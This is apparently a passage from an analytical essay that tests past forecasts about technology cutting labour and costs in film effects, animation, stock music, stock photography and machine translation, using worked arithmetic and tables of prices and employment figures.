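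Film studios buy most of their effects from outside companies, which compete for the work by bidding a fixed price. Curtin (2018) attributes the pressure on effects workers mainly to this subcontracting system. Because the companies compete on price, most of the savings from better tools go to the studio. The effects company also bears much of the risk of extra work, because a director may not know what a shot should look like until they see a version of it.

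A company that bids $10 million for work it expects to do for $9.5 million is planning on a $500,000 profit. If the director then wants a tenth of the work redone and the studio won't pay for it, the company spends another $950,000 and loses $450,000, even if the tools worked as their makers promised.

Rhythm and Hues, a Los Angeles company known for its digital animals, filed for bankruptcy in February 2013 after costs overran on *Life of Pi*. Later that month the film won the Academy Award for visual effects. Many effects workers blamed the failure on fixed bids combined with endless changes. Other effects companies failed in later years. Inverse reports that the Moving Picture Company (MPC) closed its Vancouver office soon after redesigning the hero of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, whose first version audiences had hated. A forecaster in 1993 could have correctly predicted soaring demand for digital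 effects, invested in a leading supplier, and still lost the whole investment.

Subsidies also complicate the record. IBC, which covers the media technology business, reports that Britain now gives film and television producers tax relief worth 29.25% of their spending on effects. If a £1 million effects bill qualifies in full, the producer pays about £707,500 and taxpayers cover the rest. Anyone tracking what producers pay could mistake that reduction for a saving from technology.

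Work moves to wherever such offers are best. Defector's *Inside Hollywood's Visual Effects Crisis* describes artists moving from city to city as governments compete, and working more than 14 hours a day before deadlines. A 2025 survey cited by IBC counted 120,000 effects and animation workers, with 12,354 in Los Angeles, about a tenth of the total, and 10,866 in Mumbai. In South Korea, overseas clients supplied 10% of effects work in 2010 and 56% in 2017, according to Davies and colleagues. An artist in California could therefore lose a job to Mumbai or South Korea even while hiring was booming worldwide.

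Average wages in American film and sound recording rose about as fast as wages in the whole economy, but annual pay is a poor measure of what effects artists earn per hour. Narayan and colleagues list unpaid overtime among the common working conditions in effects work. An artist who is paid for ten hours but works fourteen earns 29% less per hour than the contracted rate.

### Katzenberg's 10%

At a Bloomberg conference in Singapore on 9 November 2023, Katzenberg made a forecast with a number and a date, which is rare in this field. He said that in his day it took "500 artists five years to make a world-class animated movie", and added, "I don't think it will take 10% of that three years from now." Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%* quotes both remarks.

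The old requirement was 500 artists working for five years, or 2,500 artist-years, so a tenth of it is 250. A studio could meet that target with 50 artists working for five years or 100 working for two and a half. A stricter reading applies the 10% separately to the number of artists and to the time, so 50 artists would finish a film in six months. That is 25 artist-years, or 1% of the original labour. The looser reading is fairer to Katzenberg, since "that" most naturally refers to the whole effort. In 2026, Lang described the prediction as a cut of up to 90% in time and cost. Katzenberg did not originally mention cost, and an animated film's budget also covers voices, music and offices.

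Katzenberg didn't define "world-class" either. He was comparing future films with his own, so the fair standard is a feature-length film for cinemas with the scale and finish of a major studio's work, though people could still disagree about borderline cases. An award would be a poor test. *Flow*, a Latvian film that a small team made with free animation software for about €3.5 million, won the Academy Award for best animated feature in 2025. It almost certainly took far fewer than 250 artist-years, but its makers achieved that with a simple visual style and without generative AI.

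The deadline is also ambiguous. Katzenberg's prediction most naturally means that such a film would be released by 9 November 2026. He could also have meant that a studio starting a film on that date would need only a tenth of the labour, which nobody can check until a studio finishes one. The distinction matters because, by his own figure, a film takes five years to make. Most studio features released in 2026 must have been in development by 2021 or 2022, before the tools he was talking about existed.

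### Studio films in 2026

Studios don't normally publish the number of artist-years in a film, so the evidence on their 2026 features is indirect. Skydance provides the most telling piece. It bought Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026, has $87 billion of debt, and badly needs to convince investors that its costs will fall. In November it set out at least $6 billion of annual savings to be achieved within three years, which Lang (2026), in *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden*, breaks down as follows:

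| Source of savings | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| Corporate operations, including AI for administrative work | $2.2 billion |
| Technology, including AI coding tools | $1.4 billion |
| Outside contractors and suppliers | $1.4 billion |
| Marketing | $1.0 billion |

Skydance has not specified how much of this would come from AI. Merging two companies' departments and pressing suppliers for lower prices both save money without new technology. Its chief executive, David Ellison, expects AI to change film-making more than CGI did, but he indicated that the company's forecasts did not include AI savings in film production. If Skydance's animation studio could already make features with a tenth of the labour, he would have had good reason to tell shareholders.

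Other executives were also cautious. In October 2026 Lang attended a conference in Turin where the heads of several effects and animation companies discussed AI and jobs (*Animation And VFX Leaders Discuss AI And Jobs At View Conference*, 2026). Most treated generative AI as part of a gradual change. Shawn Walsh of Cinesite, an effects company, expected artists to be needed "for the foreseeable future". These companies employ artists and sell their work, so their heads have an interest in saying that artists will still be needed.

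The strongest evidence against the prediction comes from Katzenberg himself. Waxman (2026) reports in *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio* that in late September 2026, six weeks before his deadline, he was still only planning an animation studio built around AI. In an essay posted that week, he repeated the forecast but did not point to a film that had fulfilled it. He now has a larger financial stake in the forecast, because his investment firm also backs Cartwheel, a start-up that makes AI tools for character animation.

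### Feature-length drama for $3,000

Low-budget productions had changed greatly by then. Ang (2026), in *Will AI kill the Asian entertainment industry, or reinvent it?*, cites a report by the Chinese news outlet Caixin that some large companies in Hangzhou use AI to make 100-minute dramas for under 20,000 yuan ($2,981), or about $30 a minute. A $200 million studio film of the same length costs $2 million a minute, about 67,000 times as much.

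These dramas are a different product from a studio feature, and it isn't clear what the $2,981 covers. In the survey of Japanese animators that Davies and colleagues cite, almost 40% earned less than about $1,300 a month. Even at $1,300 a month, $2,981 would pay one person for a little over two months and leave nothing for computing. So either very few people make each drama, or the figure leaves out some of their wages. Joel Boh, a Singaporean producer, spent $6,315 on a four-minute AI film about zombies. That is almost $1,600 a minute, over 50 times what the Chinese dramas cost per minute, so the price of an AI film evidently depends on much more than the use of AI.

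The effect on output is easier to see. Chinese companies released about 128,000 microdramas (serials in very short episodes, usually watched on phones) in the first quarter of 2026. According to Chinese state media, AI made more than 95% of them, compared with almost none a year earlier. Film studios in Hengdian, China's main production centre, are now empty. Chris Shaw, who runs a film school in Singapore, told Ang that "a lot of actors and studios have suddenly disappeared". There is no count of the jobs lost, but about 25 years later, the 2001 speculation about computers replacing actors has come true in at least one part of the industry.

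Vendors go further and claim such savings for Hollywood. *We can cut production costs by 95%* (Dean, 2026) takes its figure from Nikola Todorovic, co-founder of the AI effects tool Flow Studio. To cut the cost of a whole film by that much, AI would have to affect at least 95% of the budget, which is hard to believe of most live-action films. *TV and movies are so expensive to produce* (Lake, 2025) quotes former studio executives who blame high costs on stars, rights and the scale of productions. AI could reduce the scale, but it doesn't lower what studios pay for famous actors or the rights to popular novels.

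Todorovic's 95% is a sales claim, Skydance's $6 billion is a target, and the figures from Hangzhou and Singapore are reports of what producers spent. None of these figures comes from an audited budget. An audited comparison would need to include wages, computing charges and discarded footage, and set the total against the cost of a similar film made without AI.

### Was Katzenberg right about the task?

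Some individual steps now take about 90% less time. Davies and colleagues describe K&K Design, a Japanese studio whose animators use AI to draw the frames between key poses. The job used to take a week and now takes four or five hours, nearly 90% less than a 40-hour week. Follows writes that making actors look younger took hundreds of people for *The Irishman* and *Gemini Man*, whereas a neural network did it live on set for *Here* (2024). Netflix used generative AI for a collapsing building in its series *El Eternauta*, and its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said the sequence took a tenth of the usual time. Netflix and K&K chose their own examples, so work that suits AI is likely to be over-represented.

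Savings on whole productions have been much smaller. Davies and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that AI in visual effects shortens a film's production by 10 to 15%. Newer tools have probably raised that figure, but the work AI doesn't speed up still limits the total saving. Suppose AI takes over 80% of the artists' work on an animated feature and cuts the time it takes by 95%. With the remaining 20% unchanged, the film still needs 24% of the original labour, a saving of 76%. To bring labour below 10% of the original, AI would have to greatly speed up nearly all the work, including design, acting and the corrections a director asks for at the end.

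The early tools handled those corrections poorly. Narayan and colleagues interviewed effects artists and analysed news reports from the first half of 2025. The artists found AI useful for early ideas and rough versions but of limited use for finished images. A professional effects system has to give the same result from the same inputs, so that an artist can change a character's sleeve without altering the face. The generators of 2025 often changed both. In January 2026, *The Evolving Coexistence of Man, Machine and the Art of VFX* (Hogg, 2026) still placed AI's influence mainly at the concept stage. The Chinese dramas show that such a description can quickly go out of date, at least for audiences who will accept small inconsistencies.

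The verdict on Katzenberg depends on which claim is being scored:

| Reading of the prediction | Result at 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Some animation tasks take a tenth of the time | Right |
| AI can make a feature-length drama very cheaply | Right in China, though he said "world-class" |
| A studio-quality feature is out, made with under 250 artist-years and AI | Not reached by 2026 |
| A studio starting such a film now would need under 250 artist-years | Can't be scored until one is finished |

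The third reading is the closest to what he said, so the prediction failed by its deadline. It may still come true later. If his new studio releases such a film in 2029, the prediction will have taken six years instead of three. Unlike Lucas's forecast for live-action films, this one has no obvious arithmetical limit, because artists do most of the work on an animated film and AI might eventually affect all of it.

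Katzenberg also told Waxman that lower costs would mean more films and "more jobs". If each film needed a tenth of the labour, studios would have to make more than ten times as many films of the same size to create more jobs for artists. They could instead make far more elaborate films, as they did with CGI, but then labour per film would not fall by 90%.

Early figures on jobs are inconclusive. According to AUT's *AI and visual effects*, 75% of 300 entertainment leaders in a survey published in January 2024 said that generative AI had helped to eliminate, reduce or merge jobs in their divisions. That percentage counts a leader who cut one job the same as one who cut a hundred. Duke University reports that production jobs in Los Angeles County fell by more than 35% between October 2022 and February 2026, but that period includes the 2023 strikes, cuts by streaming services and the continued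 move to subsidised locations. The decline also began before the AI video tools of 2026 existed, so they can't have caused most of it.

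## Stock music

Computers could speed up most of the work on an animated film, but the film still had to be made. A buyer who licenses stock music does not need a composer, players or a studio, so the affected steps make up nearly all of the cost. Predictions of collapsing costs should therefore be unusually likely to come true for stock music, but they are also harder to check than most because hardly anyone recorded what buyers paid.

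### Four ways to pay for a recording

Libraries sell recordings under several kinds of licence, and composers may also earn royalties when a broadcaster plays their work:

| Arrangement | Who pays, and for what | Cost of using the track again |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per use | The producer pays each time a track goes into a production, with the fee depending on audience and territory | Another fee |
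| Royalty-free | The producer pays once for a track | Often nothing |
| Subscription | The producer pays monthly or yearly for the whole catalogue | Nothing while the subscription lasts |
| Broadcast royalty | The broadcaster pays a collecting society, which passes the money to composers and publishers | Another royalty |

Broadcast royalties can be due on top of any of the other payments. "Royalty-free" usually means only that the producer owes the library nothing more, and a television channel that shows the finished programme may still owe the composer. According to Magnetic Music's *Commercial Spots*, the American library Sam Fox ran separate catalogues for music registered with ASCAP and with BMI, the two main American collecting societies.

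A fair price comparison has to be between licences that permit the same uses. When the British broadcaster ATV set up a library in 1975, its agreement with the Musicians' Union did not allow the music to be used in cinema films or as featured music in commercials. A modern licence that covers both uses would be a better product at the same price.

The simplest licence to compare is one track used as background in one online video. PremiumBeat, a royalty-free library, listed this licence at $49 in the late 2010s. Artlist, which opened in 2016, charged $199 a year for as many tracks as a subscriber wanted. Whether the subscription saved money depended on how many tracks a buyer needed. Someone who needed one track a year paid about four times as much with the subscription, while someone who needed fifty paid about $4 a track, 92% less than at PremiumBeat.

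These are list prices, which leave out negotiated discounts. For the older per-use fees, even list prices survive only in scattered rate cards, and no public series seems to track the price of a comparable licence from the 1960s to the present. Without such a series, nobody can check a forecast that licensed music would become, say, 80% cheaper.

### What it cost to fill a library

More is known about the cost of making the recordings. In 1978 the British union's standard rate for library work was £35 per player for a three-hour session, which could produce up to 20 minutes of music. An orchestra of 28 would have cost £980, or at least £49 a minute, not counting the composer, the studio or the copying of parts.

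A synthesiser could eliminate the players' fees. One composer spent a few weeks in the workshop of Robert Moog, the American synthesiser maker, and made enough music to fill an LP, which Sam Fox released in 1968. Sam Fox had no electronic music of its own because it got most of its recordings from the scores of films that ran into trouble and were never released. These recordings were also cheap because the films' producers had already paid the orchestras.

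Lower production costs didn't necessarily lower prices. Pinch and Trocco, in *Social Construction of the Early Electronic Music Synthesizer*, interviewed David Borden, who made three minutes of synthesiser music for *The Exorcist* in about a morning. The film-makers paid him a few thousand dollars, so Borden kept the saving, at least until enough other people owned synthesisers to undercut him.

### The predicted extinction of musicians

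In June 1965 Hardie Ratcliffe, general secretary of the Musicians' Union, wrote in a London newspaper that records, television and other modern technologies would eventually lead to the complete "extinction" of the musical profession. He gave no date for this prediction, so under the ten-year rule its deadline is 1975. The prediction failed, since the union was still negotiating session rates in 1978.

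The complaint Ratcliffe's union had about library music was more specific: producers could keep reusing a recording without rehiring the players. Roy (2023), in *Under suspicion*, reconstructs the dispute from the union's archive. The union ended its agreements with library publishers in 1962 and in 1965 announced a total embargo, with fines, suspension or expulsion for members who broke it. Publishers recorded in Germany, Belgium, Switzerland and the Netherlands instead. Some had already recorded abroad in the 1950s, partly because British players cost more. Other sessions went ahead in London, hidden from the union's inspector.

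The embargo makes the job losses of those years hard to interpret. London players lost library sessions to players in Cologne and Munich, while British television went on using the recordings. Anyone judging the predictions by London jobs alone could blame recorded music for losses that the union's rules had helped cause.

London members of the union asked whether library music would "create more sessions than it destroyed", which was a better question than Ratcliffe's. The answer depends on what producers would have done without it. Suppose the tracks from one library session are used in fifty programmes. If one of the fifty would otherwise have hired a similar group of players, the musicians break even, and if two would have, they lose a session. Library music could add to employment only if almost none of its users would otherwise have hired a band, and nobody seems to have counted how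 many would have.

The union gave way in 1978 and had signed agreements with ten library companies by the autumn. Roy writes that by then home studios and synthesisers were already displacing orchestral library music.

### Two attempts to keep synthesisers out

In 1969, the American Federation of Musicians negotiated a ban on synthesisers in commercials, where it had good reason to worry about their use. Time's *Instruments into our lives with Moog* reported that a Moog had already produced the fanfare in Westinghouse's television commercials and the theme that introduced colour programmes on CBS. Pinch and Trocco found that Moog's New York representative sold forty synthesisers to producers of commercial music in 1969, and that his West Coast counterpart sold more.

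A year later the fear looked exaggerated. The market for Moog's large modular machines collapsed in 1970, and in 1971 he had to sell his company. Synthesisers became common in the 1980s, after Yamaha introduced the DX7 in 1983 and sold more than 200,000. If the ban implied a forecast that synthesisers would soon replace session players, that forecast was early by a decade or more. Local 802 AFM's *Keeping the big picture in mind*, from the New York branch of the same union, says the city dominated jingle recording for many years before the work diminished. It gives no figures, so the size of the loss and how much synthesisers contributed to it are unknown.

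The British motion of May 1982 followed a tour by the singer Barry Manilow, who had used synthesisers in place of some orchestral players. It called for a ban on electronic devices "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments", according to a history quoted in MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths*. Mixdown's *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today* (2022) attributes the motion to the Central London Branch and says the union lifted its ban in the late 1990s. MusicRadar, however, reports both that a ban was never union policy and that the executive committee passed a resolution for one later in 1982. Even if there was a ban, hardly anyone enforced it, so it can't explain why British musicians kept their jobs.

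Supporters of the motion were particularly worried about theatre orchestras, and something like what they feared did happen on Broadway. The Los Angeles Times' *Strike Out the Band?* describes how the producers of *Grand Hotel* replaced eight string players with one synthesiser player. The eight were in addition to the 18 musicians the show's union contract required, so the orchestra shrank from 26 to 19, or by 27%. The contract probably saved more jobs than a ban on the synthesiser would have, because it set a minimum number of players and let the producers choose the instruments.

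### Why the number of musicians says little about session work

The nearest official figures for testing the unions' fears come from the BLS review, which also covers two photographic occupations:

| US occupation | 1988 | Projected for 2000 | Actual in 2000 | BLS error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians and singers | 229,000 | 251,000 | 245,000 | 2.5% | 7% |
| Photographers | 94,000 | 111,000 | 128,000 | 13.2% | 27% |
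| Photographic processing machine operators | 49,000 | 57,000 | 47,000 | 21.1% | 4% |

The number of musicians rose by 7% during the years when synthesisers and computers became standard in recording studios. A prediction that musicians as a whole would lose their jobs was wrong. But total American employment rose by 22% over the same period, so musicians' share of all jobs fell by about an eighth.

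The BLS forecast for musicians was off by only 2.5%, but it owed much of its accuracy to luck. When Alpert and Auyer substituted the correct industry sizes, the error grew to 26.1%, and when they substituted the correct staffing patterns instead, it was 15.3%. Most likely, the industries that hire musicians grew more than BLS expected but hired fewer musicians for their size, and the two mistakes nearly cancelled out. That would fit what Bruce MacDonald of Berklee College of Music described in 1988 in The Christian Science Monitor's *Machines behind the music* as "a burgeoning amateur experience and a shrinking professional experience". Alpert and Auyer don't explain why staffing changed, so synthesisers are only one possible cause.

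Session players are also too few to affect the total much. Hypebot's *LA Studio Musicians Income Fell 68%* cites a report by the Los Angeles Alliance for a New Economy, which found that the city's recording-session wages fell over 15 years from about $50 million a year to $15.5 million in 2013. If a full-time living is $50,000, those wages could support 1,000 players at the start and 310 at the end. The loss of 690 would be less than 0.3% of the 245,000 musicians and singers BLS counted in 2000. A session player who switched to weddings and teaching might still count as a musician, so even that small loss might not show up in the total.

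Session wages measure this work better, but they don't identify the cause of a decline. The Los Angeles report attributed the decline there to recording abroad, where players cost less. *A View from Behind the Glass* (Bubacz and Manchester, 2008) reports that New York musicians' wages from film and television recording fell by nearly 72% between one 18-month period and the next. The later period, January 2007 to June 2008, included the Hollywood writers' strike, which stopped many productions. Synthesisers had been in general use for over twenty years by then, so they are unlikely to explain such a sudden fall.

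Computers did put recording studios under pressure much earlier. In 1988 one Los Angeles studio operator told the Los Angeles Times that its profit margin had fallen from 22% to 10% at best. The newspaper's *Record Studios Face the Music* lists computerised music and home studios among the causes, along with expensive equipment and smaller budgets from record companies.

Davies and colleagues note that music sales grew from under $5 billion in 1970 to over $40 billion in 2000, and see little sign that synthesisers did any damage. American consumer prices more than quadrupled in those years, so sales only roughly doubled in real terms. Record sales are also a poor guide to players' pay, since a hit made by one person with a synthesiser can sell as well as one made with an orchestra. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that no detailed study has measured how artificial sounds affected output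 and jobs in music.

### Royalty-free libraries and composers' income

A royalty-free library can grow while its composers earn less from each track. If it shares its revenue with them:

average income per track = library revenue × composers' share ÷ number of tracks

If a library doubles its revenue while its catalogue grows tenfold, average income per track falls by 80%, even if composers receive the same share of revenue. The library could truthfully report record payments to composers in a year when most of them earned less per track than ever. A few popular tracks usually earn most of the money, so the typical track earns less than the average.

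Some libraries don't share revenue in this way. Epidemic Sound, a Swedish subscription library, pays composers an upfront fee, acquires the rights to the track, and splits the income from streaming services with them. Its customers don't have to deal with collecting societies. A composer who moves from a traditional library to this kind of contract gives up broadcast royalties for a more certain payment. The societies' figures would show a fall in royalties, whether or not the composer was worse off.

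Libraries advertise the size of their catalogues, but many are private companies or small divisions of larger ones, and their accounts rarely show what composers received. Checking claims that royalty-free music ruined composers, or gave thousands of them a living, would require income records for the same people from before and after it arrived.

### What happened to the price of a photograph

Stock photography went through the same change in licensing. In *The Rise of Crowdsourcing*, published in Wired in June 2006, the journalist Jeff Howe described a museum in Washington that had been negotiating with the photographer Mark Harmel, who offered pictures at a discounted price of $100 to $150 each. The museum then found iStockphoto, a website that sold pictures by amateurs, and licensed 56 of them for about $1 each.

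That is a fall in price of about 99%, but it is based on a single sale that Howe chose because it was striking. Harmel's own accounts show a smaller fall. He earned about $69,000 from 100 stock photographs in 2000, and $59,000 from more than 1,000 in 2005, so his income per picture fell by over 91%, from $690 to less than $59. Getty Images, the largest of the traditional agencies, bought iStockphoto in 2006 for $50 million.

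A forecast in 2000 that stock photographs would cost a tenth as much within ten years would therefore have been about right for a photographer like Harmel, but would have underestimated the fall in price for the museum. A further forecast that the number of photographers would collapse would have been wrong. BLS counted 128,000 photographers in 2000 and 139,500 in 2010. The occupational codes changed between those counts, so the growth is uncertain, but a collapse would still be visible. Most photographers earn their living from portraits, weddings and commissioned work, for which one-dollar stock photographs are no substitute.

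The earlier BLS forecast can't test the effect of these websites, because it ended in 2000, when iStockphoto was just starting. It does show that two jobs in the same trade can fare very differently. BLS projected growth of 17.5% for both photographers and film-processing machine operators. Photographers increased by 35%, while machine operators fell by 3%, before digital cameras had replaced much film. Knowing the actual staffing patterns would have cut the error for photographers from 13.2% to 3.6%.

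### CISAC's forecast for 2028

The most detailed forecast about music and generative AI is a December 2024 study that CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, commissioned from the consultancy PMP Strategy. It estimated that 24% of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028, with a loss of €4 billion in that year and €10 billion over five years. It also forecast that people who write and direct films and television would lose €12 billion over the five years. CISAC was campaigning for laws that would make AI companies pay for the works they use, so it had a reason to prefer high estimates.

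PMP Strategy combined interviews with a market model and assumed that regulation would not change. Its estimate of creators' losses includes both the income they miss when AI companies train models on their work without paying and the income they lose when customers choose AI-generated music instead. A scorer should keep these apart, because creators never had the missing licence fees. Even if no customer switched to AI music and creators earned as much as before, the forecast would count the unpaid fees as a loss.

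The 24% is also measured against what creators would have earned without AI, which nobody can observe. The published figures imply a baseline of about €16.7 billion, since €4 billion is 24% of that, leaving €12.7 billion after the loss. CISAC's member societies collected €11.75 billion for music in 2023, and growth of about 7% a year would bring that to roughly €16.5 billion in 2028. So the forecast seems to assume that collections would otherwise have kept growing at their recent rate.

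In 2025 CISAC reported that music collections for 2024 had risen to about €12.6 billion. This is consistent with the forecast, which put most of the losses in the later years. If the forecast is right, collections in 2028 should be little higher than in 2024. If they instead reach €15 billion, they would be €1.7 billion below the baseline, and the forecast loss would have been more than twice the actual one. Slower growth in streaming subscriptions, rather than AI, could also cause a shortfall. CISAC normally publishes each year's collections the following autumn, so the 2028 figure should be available in late 2029.

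The study's forecast for stock music was gloomier. It predicted that AI-generated music would account for about 60% of music libraries' revenue by 2028. The effect on composers' income also depends on the size of the market. If libraries' total revenue stayed the same, and human composers had supplied all the music before, revenue from their work would fall by 60%. But if AI helped the market grow to two and a half times its old size, the remaining 40% would equal the whole of the old market. Libraries don't report AI-generated music separately in any consistent way, so the forecast may be impossible to check even in 2029.

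Some AI companies have started paying for music since the forecast appeared. In late 2025, Universal Music reached a licensing agreement with Udio, and Warner Music with Suno, two services that generate songs from written descriptions. Such deals reduce the losses from unpaid use of music but not those from AI tracks replacing composers' work, since a licensed track can do that as easily as an unlicensed one.

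Mulligan (2026), in *What history really tells us about AI's potential*, doubts that licences will cover much of the market in the long run. He expects AI companies to train increasingly on music made by other AI systems, and thinks many of these companies will have "little-to-no exposure" to rights-holders' licences. He gives no date or market share, so the prediction can't be scored. It could be scored if it named a year and the percentage of AI music revenue that would come from services without such licences.

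## Machine translation

Predictions about translation are easier to check than predictions about licensed music. Hardly anyone recorded what a licensed track used to cost, but translators have charged by the word for decades, and in 1966 a committee of American scientists published a detailed comparison of human and machine translation prices. The first public prediction about translation dates from January 1954.

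### Sixty sentences in New York

Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* lists 65 of the Russian sentences that IBM's computer translated for reporters in New York on 7 January. Most were about organic chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". The newspapers preferred the others, which included "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning".

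An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards in Latin letters. The computer looked up each word stem and ending in a dictionary that gave at most two English equivalents, then used six rules to choose between them and put the words in order. For example, the stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", and a code attached to the ending determined which word the program printed (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). The preposition *k* has many possible translations, but the dictionary listed only "to" and "for", which was enough for these sentences.

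Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist who thought working translation might be three to five years away, also told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. This was 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary but only about 17 times its number of rules, so he must have expected each new rule to handle many more words than the first six did. Cuthbert Hurd, who led IBM's side of the project, expected a computer designed for translation in the same three to five years. Dostert added a caution, comparing the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk.

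### What ALPAC compared

Dostert and Hurd predicted what machines would do but not what a translation would cost. The first careful cost comparison came from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which three American government agencies set up in 1964 after a decade of paying for research. ALPAC (1966) estimated the cost for an imaginary agency that needed 11 million words of Russian translated each year:

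| Method | Quality | Cost per 1,000 Russian words |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on staff | Good | $40 |
| Machine translation with post-editing | Fair | $36 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $31 |
| Translators using computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $29 |
| Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS) | Fair | $22 |
| Raw machine translation | Unsatisfactory | $8 |

JPRS was a government office that sent work to part-time translators at home. Raw machine output cost 65% less than JPRS translations, but once people had corrected it, it cost about two thirds more than JPRS charged for work of similar quality.

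ALPAC also considered giving readers the raw output and treated their extra reading time as a cost:

saving per 1,000 words = human price − machine price − (readers × extra hours each × hourly pay)

Using unedited machine translation instead of the Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS) saved $13.97 per 1,000 words. But each reader needed about five extra minutes, worth 80 cents, so with 18 or more readers the lost time was worth more than the saving. One agency sent out 175 copies of most of its translations.

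The five-minute figure came from an experiment in which people took twice as long to read raw machine output. ALPAC also cited a test in which readers were only 21% slower, although they understood 25 to 29% less. At 21%, machine translation would have stopped saving money somewhere between 65 and 85 readers. That is still far below 175, so ALPAC's conclusion about widely read documents didn't depend on which test it used.

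ALPAC tested post-editing with 23 translators, who averaged 8.7 words a minute whether they translated from scratch or corrected machine output. But the four fastest translators produced 34% less when post-editing, while the four slowest produced 37% more. Eleven said they would post-edit for less than their usual rate, and six of those would accept half or less.

The ALPAC report concluded that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Hutchins (1996) writes that it ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. But he thinks its effect can be exaggerated, because Georgetown had received no money since 1963 and three other university projects had ended by 1964. Projects in Texas and at Wayne State University in Michigan continued into the 1970s. Hutchins also disputes the report's figure of $20 million for research spending. He puts it nearer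 to $12–13 million, because some of the money paid for computer equipment and unrelated work.

The comparison covered only Russian documents translated for the American government, which had plenty of translators. JPRS had about 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. Machine translation therefore had to compete with people who were already cheap and short of work. The same machine might have compared better for a language with few translators, or for a company that needed translations quickly.

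### Forecasts after ALPAC

Machine translation first succeeded in narrow fields. Moorkens and Guerberof Arenas, in *Artificial intelligence, automation and the language industry*, describe a Canadian government system that began translating weather forecasts in 1976, with people correcting the output. Babel Fish brought free translation to the web in 1997, and Google Translate followed in 2006. The earlier systems used rules written by linguists, but Google Translate learned from large collections of existing translations. In 2016 Google began switching to neural networks, which produced much more fluent text, and from late 2022 people could also ask chatbots such as ChatGPT to translate.

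As machine translation improved, forecasters began to consider whether it would replace translators. Bridget Hylak of the American Translators Association told Michigan Public (2024) that the industry had been speculating about this since 2006. Such speculation has no deadline, so the deadline under the ten-year rule is 2016.

*The Disruptions of Neural Machine Translation* cites a later forecast that did have a date, an estimate from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that machines would outperform human translators by 2024. The estimate came from a survey of AI researchers that used a lower standard, a person who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating. By 2024 the best systems had probably met that standard for widely spoken languages.

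Whether machine translation systems outperformed professionals depends on the text. Companies now publish raw machine output for online reviews and social media posts. But *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, quotes Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, as saying in June 2026 that no proper publishing house would print an uncorrected machine translation of a book. His job gives him an interest in saying so, but a single such book in a publisher's catalogue could prove him wrong.

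### Three prices for the same page

A forecast that translation will get cheaper can refer to any of three prices that have moved very differently: raw machine output, post-editing, and translation from scratch.

Unedited machine translation has become almost free. ALPAC's figure is equivalent to $5.65 per 1,000 English words, or roughly $55 in early-2020s dollars. By then Google charged businesses $20 per million characters, or about 12 cents per 1,000 words, and charged individuals nothing. More than half of the 1960s cost was wages for typists who keyed the Russian text into the machine, an expense that disappeared once documents were already digital.

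The rate for post-editing is usually based on the rate for human translation, minus a discount. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* gives two examples. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said one large agency had paid $5 per minute of video and cut this to $1.50 when it moved to post-editing. At 150 spoken words a minute, the rate fell from about 3 cents a word to 1 cent. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies in her field had cut their rates by about half.

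Rates for human translation have also fallen in China. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), a business news article, describes four translators' experience.

| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output, 1,000 English words, after inflation | About $55 in the mid-1960s | $0.12 in the early 2020s | −99.8% |
| Czech subtitles, one minute of video | $5 from scratch | $1.50 for post-editing | −70% |
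| Legal, financial and academic texts | Full rate | Half rate for post-editing | −50% |
| Chinese written translation, 1,000 characters | 350–500 yuan in 2017 | 150–200 yuan in 2026 | About −60% |

The last row exaggerates the fall because it compares a 2017 rate for high-end work with a typical rate for 2026. Translators who deal directly with clients can still get 200 to 250 yuan, while agencies offer beginners as little as 30 or 40. Prices have risen for conference interpreting, where a person translates speech on the spot. Anna, who runs a small translation company, charged 3,500 yuan a day for it in 2017 and can now charge 8,000.

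No public data series seems to track the price of comparable human translation from the 1960s onward. JPRS charged $16 per 1,000 English words, or about 17 cents a word in 2026 money, but it charged the same rate for Chinese poetry as for a Russian newspaper.

### How agencies set the discount

An agency that moves to post-editing decides how much faster the work should go and lowers the rate to match. If it cuts the rate by a fraction *d*, a translator keeps the same hourly income only by working faster:

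speed needed ÷ old speed = 1 ÷ (1 − *d*)

To earn the same income, a translator has to work twice as fast at a 50% discount and more than three times as fast at Čermoch's 70% discount. Suppose she translates 2,400 words a day at 10 cents a word and earns $240. At 5 cents a word, she would have to correct 4,800 words a day to earn the same amount. If she manages only 3,600, her daily income falls to $180, even though she is working 50% faster.

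Agencies set the discount for correcting machine translations before anyone knows how many errors they contain. Errors are harder to spot in the output of neural systems, because a fluent sentence can still be wrong. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that checking this output properly is "two or three times harder" than translating, for half the pay. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that calling the work "fixing" helps justify the lower rate, because it implies that the machine has already done most of the translation.

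Chinese agencies also pay less, or nothing, for repeated text, which they find with software that compares each sentence with the rest of the document and with earlier translations. If a fifth of a document is repeated and the agency pays nothing for it, a translator whose rate is 150 yuan per 1,000 characters earns an average of 120. A survey of rates alone would miss this cut.

None of these figures show what clients pay. If a client pays an agency 20 cents a word and the translator gets half of that, halving the translator's rate lowers the client's price by at most 25%, and the agency may keep the saving.

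### A trillion words a month

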